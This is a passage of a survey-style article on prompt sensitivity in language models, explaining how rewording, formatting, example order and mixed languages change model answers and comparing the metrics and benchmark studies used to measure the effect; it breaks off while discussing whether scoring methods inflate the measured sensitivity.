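# Prompt sensitivity of language models: why small changes of wording, format or language change the answer

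## What prompt sensitivity is and how it is measured

A language model is prompt-sensitive if altering a request without altering its meaning changes the model's answer. The prompt is the request plus anything else a user or program sends with it. Researchers have studied the effect with reworded questions, rearranged layouts, typing errors and questions that mix two languages. Users rarely learn that a different phrasing would have produced a different answer, and a model's published test score usually comes from a single phrasing.

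Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) give a typical pair of differently worded prompts in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*. They asked LLaMA 3.1, an open model from Meta, which American actor and comedian, known as Newman in the sitcom *Seinfeld*, also stars in *The Exes* on the channel TV Land. The model correctly answered "Wayne Knight". They then asked for "the name of the American actor who played Newman" and who appears in the same TV Land comedy. The model answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star", which describes Knight but doesn't name him.

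The pair comes from PromptSET, a collection of 11,469 trivia questions, each with nine rewordings written by language models. Razavi and colleagues put all ten versions of each question to two models. When a model failed on the original wording, it sometimes answered a rewording correctly, though most often only one of the ten versions worked. The models' predictions of whether they could answer a given wording were right only 17 to 52 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. The rewordings were not jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

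### From prompt to answer

Before a model reads a text, software splits it into tokens, which are often pieces of words. An edit that a person would barely notice can change the sequence of tokens. In an example from *perturber* (Tran, 2026), doubling a few spaces in a short question increased its length from seven tokens to nine.

The model computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the tokens so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adjusted by a setting called temperature. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and a temperature near zero is effectively greedy decoding. Suppose a model assigns "Khartoum" a probability of 0.41 and "Sudan" 0.39. If a rewording lowers the first by 0.02 and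 raises the second by 0.02, their order reverses and the answer changes under greedy decoding.

Most experiments use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Each question goes into a template, the fixed wording and layout around it. For example, a template might put "Question:" before the question, list four options lettered A to D after it, and end with "Answer:". A template may also include a few solved examples. Researchers call a prompt "zero-shot" if it has no examples and "one-shot" if it has one.

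Including even one example in the prompt can reduce a model's sensitivity. In *POSIX*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) changed the template of multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and measured the effect on a scale where zero means no sensitivity. For Mistral 7B, one example cut the score from 1.22 to 0.20, and a second and third brought no further reduction. The instruction-tuned version's score fell only slightly, from 1.46 to 1.39.

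Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good replies. A base model has not had this training and has only learned to continue text. Chatterjee and colleagues found mixed results when they compared the prompt sensitivity of tuned and base models. In three of four model families, the tuned version was less sensitive to the template of a multiple-choice question. On open-ended requests, the tuned version was more sensitive to paraphrase in all four families. For OLMo 7B, measured sensitivity to paraphrase was 0.28 in the base model and 0.63 in the tuned version. The tuned versions had also been trained on human preferences, so instruction tuning may not be the only cause of these differences.

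An experimenter can mark a model's written answer by reading it or by using an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether the answer matches the correct one. Log-likelihood scoring skips the written reply and takes the listed option with the highest probability under the model as its answer. Researchers dispute how much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring method.

### Which changes leave the meaning alone

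A meaning-preserving change is an edit that would not change a competent reader's answer, such as doubling some of the spaces in a question. In one of Tran's examples, a model switched its answer to "Which of these objects is opaque?" from "a brick wall" to "stained glass windows" after this edit.

PromptSET also contains a doubtful case. The original question asks at which city the Blue and White Niles meet, and the rewording asks at which "geographical location". The expected answer is Khartoum. "In Sudan" would be a fair answer to the second version but would be marked wrong, so the fault could lie in the rewording rather than the model. Razavi and colleagues require a rewording $p'$ of a prompt $p$ to have a similarity to $p$ above some threshold, $\mathrm{Sim}(p,p')>\tau$, and to express the same information need, $I_p=I_{p'}$. A program can check the similarity, but whether two questions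 like the Nile pair express the same need is a matter of judgement.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts an edit as preserving meaning if the expected answer to the task stays the same and the reader still has everything needed to reach it. GPT-5 applied this test to 2,400 questions with typing errors, dropped small words, or words run together or split, and found five failures. These came from edits to words that express a question's logic, as when a split inside "greater than" alters the comparison.

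Tran used a different judge, Llama-3.3-70B, and a different test, whether the two texts have the same meaning. Only 74 per cent of word-level edits passed, compared with the 99.8 per cent reported by Romanou and colleagues. The two sets of edits also differ, and Tran used just six source texts, so the gap has more than one possible cause. "Same meaning" is probably a harder test to pass than "same answer", so it helps to know which one an experiment used.

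Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, filtered paraphrases more heavily, discarding those that shared 80 per cent or more of their words with the original. The rest had to pass an LLM judge and a separate model that checks whether each question implies the other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs and confirmed between 92 and 98 per cent, depending on the benchmark.

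Rewrites that accidentally change a question's meaning may explain only a few of the changed answers. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tests a model that answers questions about medical images. Only ten of the 114 changed answers came from rewrites that altered the clinical question or reversed its meaning.

The language of a prompt can also change while its meaning stays the same. Code-switching, which some authors call code-mixing, is the use of two or more languages in one text or conversation. In "Mujhe kal ek meeting attend karni hai" ("I have to attend a meeting tomorrow"), Hindi is the matrix language, which supplies the grammar, and English is the embedded language, whose words the speaker inserts. The sentence is also romanised, meaning that the Hindi is written in Latin letters instead of its own script, as many people type it on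 a phone.

### Telling sensitivity from chance

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so if an experimenter runs each of two wordings once and gets different answers, the wording may not be the cause. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10 to 34 per cent of the variance to repeated sampling alone.

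Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness, but some randomness remains because computer chips round numbers. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), tiny differences in intermediate values can grow until the model selects a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this numerical noise hardly affects probabilities close to 0 or 1 but matters between 0.2 and 0.8. Some models, including GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) therefore ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, and the success rate stayed close to 96 per cent.

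The simpler way to control for random variation between runs is to decode greedily and fix the random seed where possible, though a little variation remains. The better way is to run each wording several times and compare the variation within one wording to the variation across wordings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) defines the noise for a question as the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten runs of one wording, and the prompt effect as the standard deviation over 30 wordings at temperature zero. If the prompt effect is no larger than the noise, there is little reason to attribute the differences to wording.

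Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the marks themselves. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question, $P$ the version of the prompt and $R$ the run. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_{P,R}[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y\mid D,P])\big]+\mathbb{E}_{D,P}\big[\mathrm{Var}_R(Y\mid D,P)\big].$$

The terms measure, in order, how much questions differ in difficulty, how much the version of the prompt matters within a question, and how much repeated runs of the same prompt differ. The prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models they tested, and for more than a quarter for the commercial models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5). They call these figures upper bounds because they ran each prompt only once, so the prompt term also includes the variance between runs.

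### Measures of sensitivity

An invented example shows why researchers need more than one measure. A model answers four multiple-choice questions, each in three wordings:

| Question | Correct answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | A | D |
| 3 | A | C | A | C |
| 4 | C | A | B | D |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The simplest measure is the spread, the accuracy under the best template minus the accuracy under the worst. With $A_t$ for the accuracy under template $t$, $\bar A$ for the mean and $T$ for the number of templates, the spread and the standard deviation across templates are

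$$\text{spread}=\max_t A_t-\min_t A_t,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t (A_t-\bar A)^2}.$$

The spread can be large, and Faghih and colleagues cite layout changes that moved accuracy by up to 76 points. But it depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so it tends to grow as an experimenter tries more templates. The standard deviation uses the scores from all the templates. In the table, both measures are zero, although only question 1 got the same answer with every template.

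**Flip rate.** A flip is a change in the answer to one question when only the wording, format or script changes. The flip rate in *PSF-Med* (2026) is the share of questions on which at least one paraphrase yields a different answer from the original:

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\,p\in P(q_i): M(q_i)\neq M(p)\big].$$

Here $M(q_i)$ is the model's answer to question $i$ and $P(q_i)$ is the set of its paraphrases. With wording 1 as the original, the table gives a flip rate of 75 per cent. Adding a paraphrase can raise the flip rate but never lower it, so a rate based on three paraphrases is not comparable with one based on twenty. The choice of original seems to matter little. On 500 questions, a count over all pairs of paraphrases correlated at 0.94 with this flip rate and ranked the models in the same order.

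Faghih and colleagues also count the questions a model gets right under every wording (25 per cent in the table) and under at least one (75 per cent). Their mismatch rate is the share of questions where the grade of the original answer differs from the most common grade across all versions. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, the small open model Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9 per cent both on the original wording and by majority vote, but its mismatch rate was 23 per cent. Some of these mismatches were between a wrong answer and no answer, which were graded separately. The stronger GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 9 per cent on the same benchmark.

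Tran describes a similar case, in which swapping easily confused words, such as "of" and "off", changed around fifty of each model's answers to 1,172 science questions. Accuracy stayed almost the same because the gains and losses cancelled out.

**PromptSensiScore.** Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, compare every pair of prompts for the same question. If $Y(p)$ is the mark under prompt $p$, and $P$ the set of prompts, the score for one question is

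$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|Y(p_i)-Y(p_j)|}{\binom{|P|}{2}},$$

and the PromptSensiScore is the average of $S$ over all questions. One failure among twelve prompts gives $11/66=0.17$, and three failures give $27/66=0.41$. The most that right-or-wrong marking can produce with twelve prompts is an even split, $36/66=0.55$, so the scale does not run to 1. Zhuo and colleagues treat a score below 0.1 as robust.

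By that measure, a model that performs better can also be more sensitive to the prompt. On programming problems, GPT-4o averaged 80 per cent with a sensitivity score of 0.15, while Llama-3-70B averaged 71 per cent with a score of 0.07. GPT-4o tended to solve hard problems under some prompts and fail them under others, while Llama-3-70B tended to fail them under all prompts.

In the invented table, questions 2 and 3 each score 2/3, and the average over all questions is 0.33. The model gave three different answers to question 4, but the question scores zero because all three were wrong.

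**Sensitivity and consistency.** Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, avoid that blind spot by ignoring correctness. Their measures are for classification, where a model assigns each text $x$ to one of $C$ classes. They average the model's predictions over $Q$ rewordings $\rho_i$ of the instruction (30 in their experiments) and take the entropy of the result, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

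$$p_\tau(y\mid x)\approx\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}p(y\mid x,\rho_i),\qquad S_\tau(x)=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y}p_\tau(y\mid x)\ln p_\tau(y\mid x).$$

With the four letters in the table as classes, question 4 now has the highest sensitivity, 0.79. Questions 2 and 3 have 0.46 each, question 1 has zero, and the average is 0.43. Programmers can use this measure on unlabelled data because it doesn't require an answer key.

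Consistency does need the key. It asks whether two texts $x$ and $x'$ that belong to the same class receive similar predictions:

$$C_y(x,x')=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big|p_\tau(c\mid x)-p_\tau(c\mid x')\big|.$$

When sensitivity is high and consistency is low, a rewording that makes the model mislabel one text leaves the label of another text in the same class unchanged, so a single change to the instruction is unlikely to fix both. When sensitivity is near zero, consistency mostly reflects how hard the task is. Llama-3-70B, sorting texts from the Web of Science dataset into seven classes, had a sensitivity of only 0.04 and a consistency of 0.48. Its label for a given text rarely changed when the prompt was reworded, but it often gave different labels to texts of the same class.

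**POSIX.** All the measures so far can miss a change that stops short of altering the answer. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, describe prompt sensitivity as a difference between whole distributions of answers, and the index of Chatterjee and colleagues works on probabilities too. Take $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with the same intent, and let $y_j$ be the model's response to $x_j$, with a length of $\ell_j$ tokens. The sensitivity on this set is

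$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\big|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\big|}{\ell_j},$$

and POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all the sets. Each term measures how much more or less likely a response becomes when another prompt takes the place of the one that produced it. Suppose two wordings both yield the one-token answer "B", with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second. No answer has flipped, yet with natural logarithms $\psi=\ln 2\approx 0.69$. On the same reading, Mistral 7B's 1.22 corresponds to a typical factor of about 3.4 per token, and its 0.20 after one example to a factor of about 1.2. The index requires the model's own probabilities, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of wordings.

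**Rank correlation.** People who choose between models may care less about any one score than about the order. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of $n$ models under two wordings. Without ties it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places model $i$ moves. It is 1 when the order stays the same and −1 when it reverses. Among six models, a swap between two neighbours gives 0.94.

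Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models before and after each prompt edit, and a single edit changed the order in 63 per cent of cases. Adding quotation marks or blank lines around a zero-shot prompt lowered the average correlation between the two rankings to 0.63–0.67, a considerably larger change than two neighbouring models swapping places. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left the correlation at 0.87–0.91.

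Scores under two wordings of a prompt can have a correlation of 1 even if every model scores ten points lower under one of them. *AlienBench* (2026), which compares six wordings of a creative-writing prompt, therefore uses both the correlation and the mean absolute difference, which is the average distance between a model's scores under two wordings.

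## Changing the layout of a prompt

Changing a prompt's layout is a cleaner test of prompt sensitivity than paraphrasing, because the words of the question stay the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built FormatSpread, a program that lays out the same prompt in many ways, searches for the layouts with the highest and lowest accuracy, and reports the difference. The 76-point change that Faghih and colleagues cite comes from this experiment and is far from typical.

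### How FormatSpread generates formats

Each prompt in the experiment consists of an instruction, one or more solved examples and the question to answer. FormatSpread divides the examples and the question into fields. A field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A hand-written grammar lists what can vary:

- the separator after a descriptor, for example a colon, a double colon, a dash or a line break
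- the spacing or punctuation that joins one field to the next
- the casing of the descriptor (as written, title case, capitals or lower case)
- the labels of the answer options, which combine a numbering style (1, A, a or Roman numerals) with a wrapper, as in (A), A. or [A].

The wording of the descriptors stays the same, so "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Other rules exclude layouts that people would rarely write, such as one with a line break after each descriptor but not between fields.

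Sclar and colleagues illustrate the grammar with a task in which the model has to say which of two words comes first in a sentence. Here is one question in two formats:

| Part of the question | Format 1 | Format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Over the lazy dog | Over the lazy dog |
| Heading | OPTIONS: | OPTIONS: |
| Options | CHOICE (A): lazy; CHOICE (B): dog | CHOICE (I): lazy; CHOICE (II): dog |
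| Ending | ANSWER: | ANSWER: |

The program also replaces A and B with I and II in the instruction and the solved example, so the prompt stays coherent. The same grammar could turn the first option into "Choice [a] - lazy".

### Searching on a limited budget

Sclar and colleagues count 1,000 questions per task, so a full test of 320 formats would take 320,000 answers from the model. They allowed 40,000. Divided evenly, that is 125 questions per format, and with so few questions the standard error of a score is about four points. FormatSpread therefore uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for problems like finding the best-paying of many slot machines without wasting coins on the poor ones. It works as follows:

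1. Give every format the same starting estimate, based on the accuracy $x$ of the task's original format. The estimate is a probability distribution, $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,5)$ with $\alpha=5x/(1-x)$, and its mean is $x$. If the original format scores 60 per cent, every format starts at $\mathrm{Beta}(7.5,\,5)$.
2. Draw one random number from each format's distribution and pick the format with the highest number.
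3. Test that format on ten new questions. Add the number of correct answers to the first parameter and the number of wrong answers to the second. Nine correct answers would change $\mathrm{Beta}(7.5,\,5)$ to $\mathrm{Beta}(16.5,\,6)$ and raise the mean from 0.60 to 0.73.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone. Formats that do well get more questions. An untested format keeps a wide distribution, so it still has a chance of producing the highest number.
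5. Spend the other half of the budget looking for the worst format, by picking the lowest number each time. The counts from the first half carry over.

In a comparison with a budget of 51,200 answers, this method's estimate was within one point of the true spread, while dividing the budget evenly gave an estimate within four points.

A simpler search, which changes one feature at a time and keeps whatever helps, works only if similar formats have similar accuracy. Sclar and colleagues tested this with chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about 33 per cent of the chains. This would happen a third of the time if the scores were in random order, since two of the six possible orders of three scores rise or fall throughout, so the search can't rely on one improvement leading to another.

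### The typical spread and the extreme

The experiment covered 53 tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice and 34 classification. The models were LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and GPT-3.5. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The 76-point spread for LLaMA-2-13B was about ten times the median.

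These figures depend on the number of formats tested. Testing twenty formats instead of ten would raise the spread by five points or more on about 17 per cent of tasks. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, and GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The two models are hard to compare because Sclar and colleagues scored LLaMA-2-70B by log-likelihood but had to check the beginning of GPT-3.5's written replies.

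A single edit can change accuracy greatly. On a task that sorts passages by type of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B from 4 to 83 per cent under log-likelihood scoring. When the experimenters marked the written replies instead, the version with colons scored higher, at 61 per cent against 33. This gives some support to the objection that the scoring method inflates such spreads. Most single edits had much smaller effects, and only 11 per cent changed accuracy by at least five points under log-likelihood scoring.

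Larger models were still sensitive, as LLaMA-2-70B shows. Giving it five solved examples instead of one made little difference. The maximum spread fell only from 87.6 to 84.1 points, and a quarter of tasks still had spreads of 31 points or more. But Chatterjee and colleagues found that the whole improvement for Mistral 7B came from the first example, and FormatSpread could not have detected such an effect because every prompt in the experiment had at least one example.

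Instruction tuning did not remove the spread in Falcon-7B either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that tuning raises average performance but leaves prompt sensitivity largely unchanged. That conclusion is slightly more pessimistic than the mixed results of Chatterjee and colleagues.

When one format beat another on one model, it also beat it on a second model in only 56 to 61 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50 per cent. Testing all models with the same format therefore doesn't make a comparison fair. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by two points or more under one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that the other would lead by two points or more under a different one.

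Some of the formats are unusual, such as putting a double colon after "Answer", and Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that people are more likely to use some than others. The maximum spread may therefore overstate the variation an ordinary user would encounter.

### The order of examples and answer options

Sclar and colleagues kept the solved examples in a fixed order, because order itself affects the results. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that reordering the same examples could lower a model's performance from near the best of the time to random guessing. This happened in models of all sizes, and an order that worked well for one model did not work well for another.

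More recent measurements have found smaller effects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, put ten sets of examples into ten orders each and tested open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5-nano. Reordering a set produced an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and replacing the set produced 2.3. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 against 2.0). If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of ten orders should score about three standard deviations, or six points, above the worst. That is close to FormatSpread's median for ten formats.

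A developer can find a good order by trying several on about 250 questions with known answers, but that order may not help on other tasks. The best order for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, did no better than an average order on the harder MATH benchmark.

The order of the answer options matters too. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* (2024) reordered the texts of the options but kept the labels A to D in place, and found that this can lower accuracy on MMLU. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) used questions whose correct answer was always D and swapped only the first two options. Even this affected the models' answers, and GPT-3.5-turbo lost more accuracy than GPT-4. However, reordering does not always preserve meaning, since an option like "both A and B" may become false when the others move.

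### Varying several choices together

A real prompt combines all of these choices. In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) varied five of them at once: six styles of answer label, seven separators between options, six orders of the options, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and either no solved examples or five. That makes $6\times7\times6\times13\times2=6{,}552$ versions of each question. They took 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and collected about 250 million answers from small open models in the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families.

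The widest range they report is for OLMo on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text from four options. Accuracy ranged from 1 to 99 per cent depending on the prompt. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so a model that scores 1 per cent must be systematically choosing wrong answers. The order of the options may be part of the reason. One of the six orders always puts the correct answer first, so a model that always chose the first option would score 100 per cent with that order and do very badly with any order that put the correct answer last.

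Changing one choice has a far smaller effect when averaged over all the others. For Mistral, the phrasing of the instruction changed average accuracy by 8 points. Mistral's score with the original prompts was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts in 35 of the 57 MMLU subjects, so a published score based on the usual prompt may overstate its accuracy.

Solved examples consistently narrowed the range of scores, though the range usually stayed above 20 points. This fits the results of Chatterjee and colleagues, because Habba and colleagues compared five examples with none, not with one.

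DOVE also found that, when there is little money for testing, picking the best label style, the best separator and so on separately works better than picking the best complete prompt tested so far. This is probably because every test of a label style adds evidence about it, whatever the rest of the prompt looks like, while any one complete prompt gets only a few tests.

### Layout changes on newer models

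More capable models may be less sensitive to layout. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. No format was always best, and GPT-4 was less sensitive to the format than GPT-3.5, though still affected by it.

But large spreads also appeared in the later GPT-4o. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between solved examples. They tried 30 characters, including a line break, a comma and a hash sign. All the open models in the table are instruction-tuned.

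| Model | Best on MMLU (%) | Worst on MMLU (%) | Spread on MMLU (points) | Spread on ARC-Challenge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 33.7 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 | 41.5 | 23.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 | 30.8 | 29.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 | 64.2 | 16.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 33.0 | 45.6 | not given |

GPT-4o had the largest spread, but its worst score, with a question mark between the examples, looks like an outlier. It is four standard deviations below the model's average of 69.3 per cent over the 30 characters. The spread also depends on the benchmark, and the same open models had much smaller spreads on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Su and colleagues did not try to get the best score out of each model, and a set-up that did might produce smaller spreads.

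Part of the problem is probably that the models failed to separate one example from the next. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the separator, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU rose from 49.7 to 63.9 per cent.

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put questions from seven benchmarks into five templates, which asked for a bare answer, a JSON object, labelled lines, labelled lines between markers, or some reasoning followed by an answer. The average spread over the seven benchmarks was 76.3 points for Phi-4, 55.4 for Gemma-2-9B and 22.1 for Mistral-7B, but only 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

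Phi-4's result is weak evidence about the model's knowledge. When asked for JSON, it began 85 per cent of its replies with a formatting mark that the instructions forbade. The scoring program could extract an answer from fewer than 3 per cent of the replies and counted the rest as wrong. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which leaves hardly any room for the reasoning that one of the templates calls for. These templates change what the model has to write as well as how the question looks, so they do not test layout alone.

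The models tested by Su and colleagues and by Mehta all date from 2024. Romanou and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but their estimate of the prompt's effect covers typing errors as well as layout.

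## Rewording the instruction, and whether the scoring is to blame

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded instructions, which FormatSpread had not done, and collected about 6.5 million answers from 20 models on 39 tasks. They found that paraphrasing an instruction could change both a model's score and its rank among the other models. None of the models is newer than 2023, but most of the later argument about rewording starts from this experiment.

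### Hundreds of wordings for one task

The tasks came from three benchmarks. LMENTRY contains simple language puzzles, such as writing a word without a given letter. BIG-bench Hard and BIG-bench Lite are selections from a large collection of reasoning and knowledge tasks. For LMENTRY and BIG-bench Hard, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 200 versions of each instruction on average. A member of the team read every version and accepted 90 per cent for LMENTRY and 84 per cent for BIG-bench Hard. Sixteen open models then answered 100 questions under each version, though only the eleven largest were tested on BIG-bench Hard.

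To see whether the versions ranked the models alike, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's $W$. Suppose $m$ templates each rank $n$ models. Add up the ranks that each model receives, and let $V$ be the variance of these $n$ rank sums. Then

$$W=\frac{12\,V}{m^2\,(n^2-1)}.$$

If three templates rank three models in the same order, the models' rank sums are 3, 6 and 9, and $W=1$. If each model comes first once, second once and third once, every sum is 6 and $W=0$. With hundreds of templates, $W$ is almost equal to the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from pairs of templates.

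$W$ ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks. In one case, the model T0pp ranked first of eleven under one template and ninth under another. This is an extreme example, picked from the nearly 20,000 pairs that 200 templates make. But a significance test found real differences between templates on 21 of the 25 tasks, so chance doesn't explain the overall pattern.

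Replacing one word caused some of the largest changes. All the examples below ask for a word without a certain letter, the task on which the ranking varied most from template to template.

| Model | Wording 1 | Accuracy (%) | Wording 2 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Write a word that excludes… | 19 | Write a word that lacks… | 81 |
| Flan-T5-large | Write a word that excludes… | 54 | Write a word that lacks… | 12 |
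| Falcon-7B | …does not contain… | 81 | …does not have… | 19 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Create a word that excludes… | 81 | Create a term that excludes… | 42 |

Flan-T5-XL and Flan-T5-large belong to the same family, but the same edit helped one and hurt the other. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/26, so the task probably had 26 questions, one per letter of the alphabet. That would give each accuracy a standard error of up to ten points. A 62-point change is still far too large to be due to chance, but Mizrahi and colleagues chose these pairs from a great many because the differences were large.

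The original instruction tended to score better than its paraphrases. In a smaller test with four OpenAI models, it beat the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5 per cent of cases, and for davinci, the oldest model, by 21 points on average. DOVE produced a similar result for Mistral. The original may be better written than GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases. However, rankings also varied on BIG-bench Lite, where people wrote the paraphrases.

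Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the purpose. A programmer who will put every request into one fixed template needs the model's best score over all templates, checked on fresh questions. Someone who wants to know how a model copes with different users needs the average score. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74 per cent with its best template and 17 per cent on average.

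### Which rewordings matter most

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) sorts rewordings by the linguistic change they make, into 26 types in six groups. The groups include vocabulary, syntax (the arrangement of a sentence) and morphology (the forms of words, which here includes changing "should" to "must"). A version of GPT-3.5 trained for the purpose rewrote the instructions of 120 tasks once for each type. Five open models, the largest with 104 billion parameters, answered 200 questions with each version.

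Changing the vocabulary brought the largest median gain, 1.26 per cent, followed by changing the syntax, at 1.19 per cent. These medians are small because they combine large gains and large losses. On summarisation, changing the morphology raised Command R+'s score by 23.6 per cent and lowered LLaMA 3 8B's by 16.4 per cent. No type of change helped consistently across tasks, so the ranking is of little use to someone rewriting a particular prompt.

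The size of the edit didn't predict its effect either. Wahle and colleagues measured how much each paraphrase changed the instruction's length, word order and vocabulary, and found that these changes had almost no correlation with performance. They also used a web corpus of 350 billion tokens as a stand-in for the models' training data, and searched it for the passage most similar to each prompt. Most of the successful paraphrases were no closer to the corpus than the original was.

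Some of the rewordings add information. For example, "Determine how people feel about this text" became a request to decide whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. The new version gives the model the labels to use, so a better score doesn't show that the model is sensitive to wording alone. The scoring is also questionable because it uses ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words gets a low mark.

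Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tried five rewriting strategies on 12,000 complex instructions:

- rebuilding the sentences and replacing words with synonyms
- adding unrelated background, such as historical trivia
- changing the style, for example to that of a legal contract or a casual chat
- adding hedges such as "roughly" and conditions such as "if applicable"
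- adding typing errors and irregular spacing.

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two versions of each instruction per strategy, Qwen-plus answered all eleven versions, and Grok-4-fast marked the answers from 1 to 100. Xie and colleagues compare the strategies only by how far each one moved the text in an embedding space, where similar texts are close together. Typing errors moved it furthest (0.36) and hedges least (0.07). The paper does not rank the strategies by their effect on the marks.

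Their main finding is that instructions with high average marks also have stable marks. If $x$ is the standard deviation of the eleven marks and $y$ their mean, the best-fitting line is

$$y=93.60-1.083x,\qquad R^2=0.70.$$

An instruction whose marks vary by 5 points would average about 88, and one whose marks vary by 20 would average about 72. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but much of it is probably arithmetic. If ten answers get 90 and one gets 30, the low mark reduces the mean from 90 to 84.5 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 17. Marks that average near 100 also can't vary much.

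The marking may also exaggerate the variation. The judge had to give two answers different marks even if they differed only subtly. It also compared every answer with the original instruction, so Qwen-plus could lose marks for correctly following a vaguer rewording.

The stable, high-scoring instructions contained more technical terms, such as "algorithm", and more explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". When a program added such phrases to programming requests, the standard deviation of the marks fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the mean rose from 77 to 83. On creative writing, the standard deviation fell by half, but the mean also fell, from 79 to 73. These additions narrow the request. If a user asks for a function to sort a list and the program specifies the QuickSort method, the new prompt is a different request.

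### The objection that the scoring is to blame

Mizrahi and colleagues marked the BIG-bench tasks by exact match, so a reply counted as correct only if it was identical to the listed answer. If a paraphrase leads a model to write "The answer is B" instead of "B", the model's score drops even though it chose the same option. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from this kind of scoring.

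They tested four open models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. They used greedy decoding for all answers. The three multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond (a set of very hard science questions), shared one set of templates, which differed in the instruction and the option labels. Five of the 12 also asked for a reply in a set form, such as "I have chosen option [choice]".

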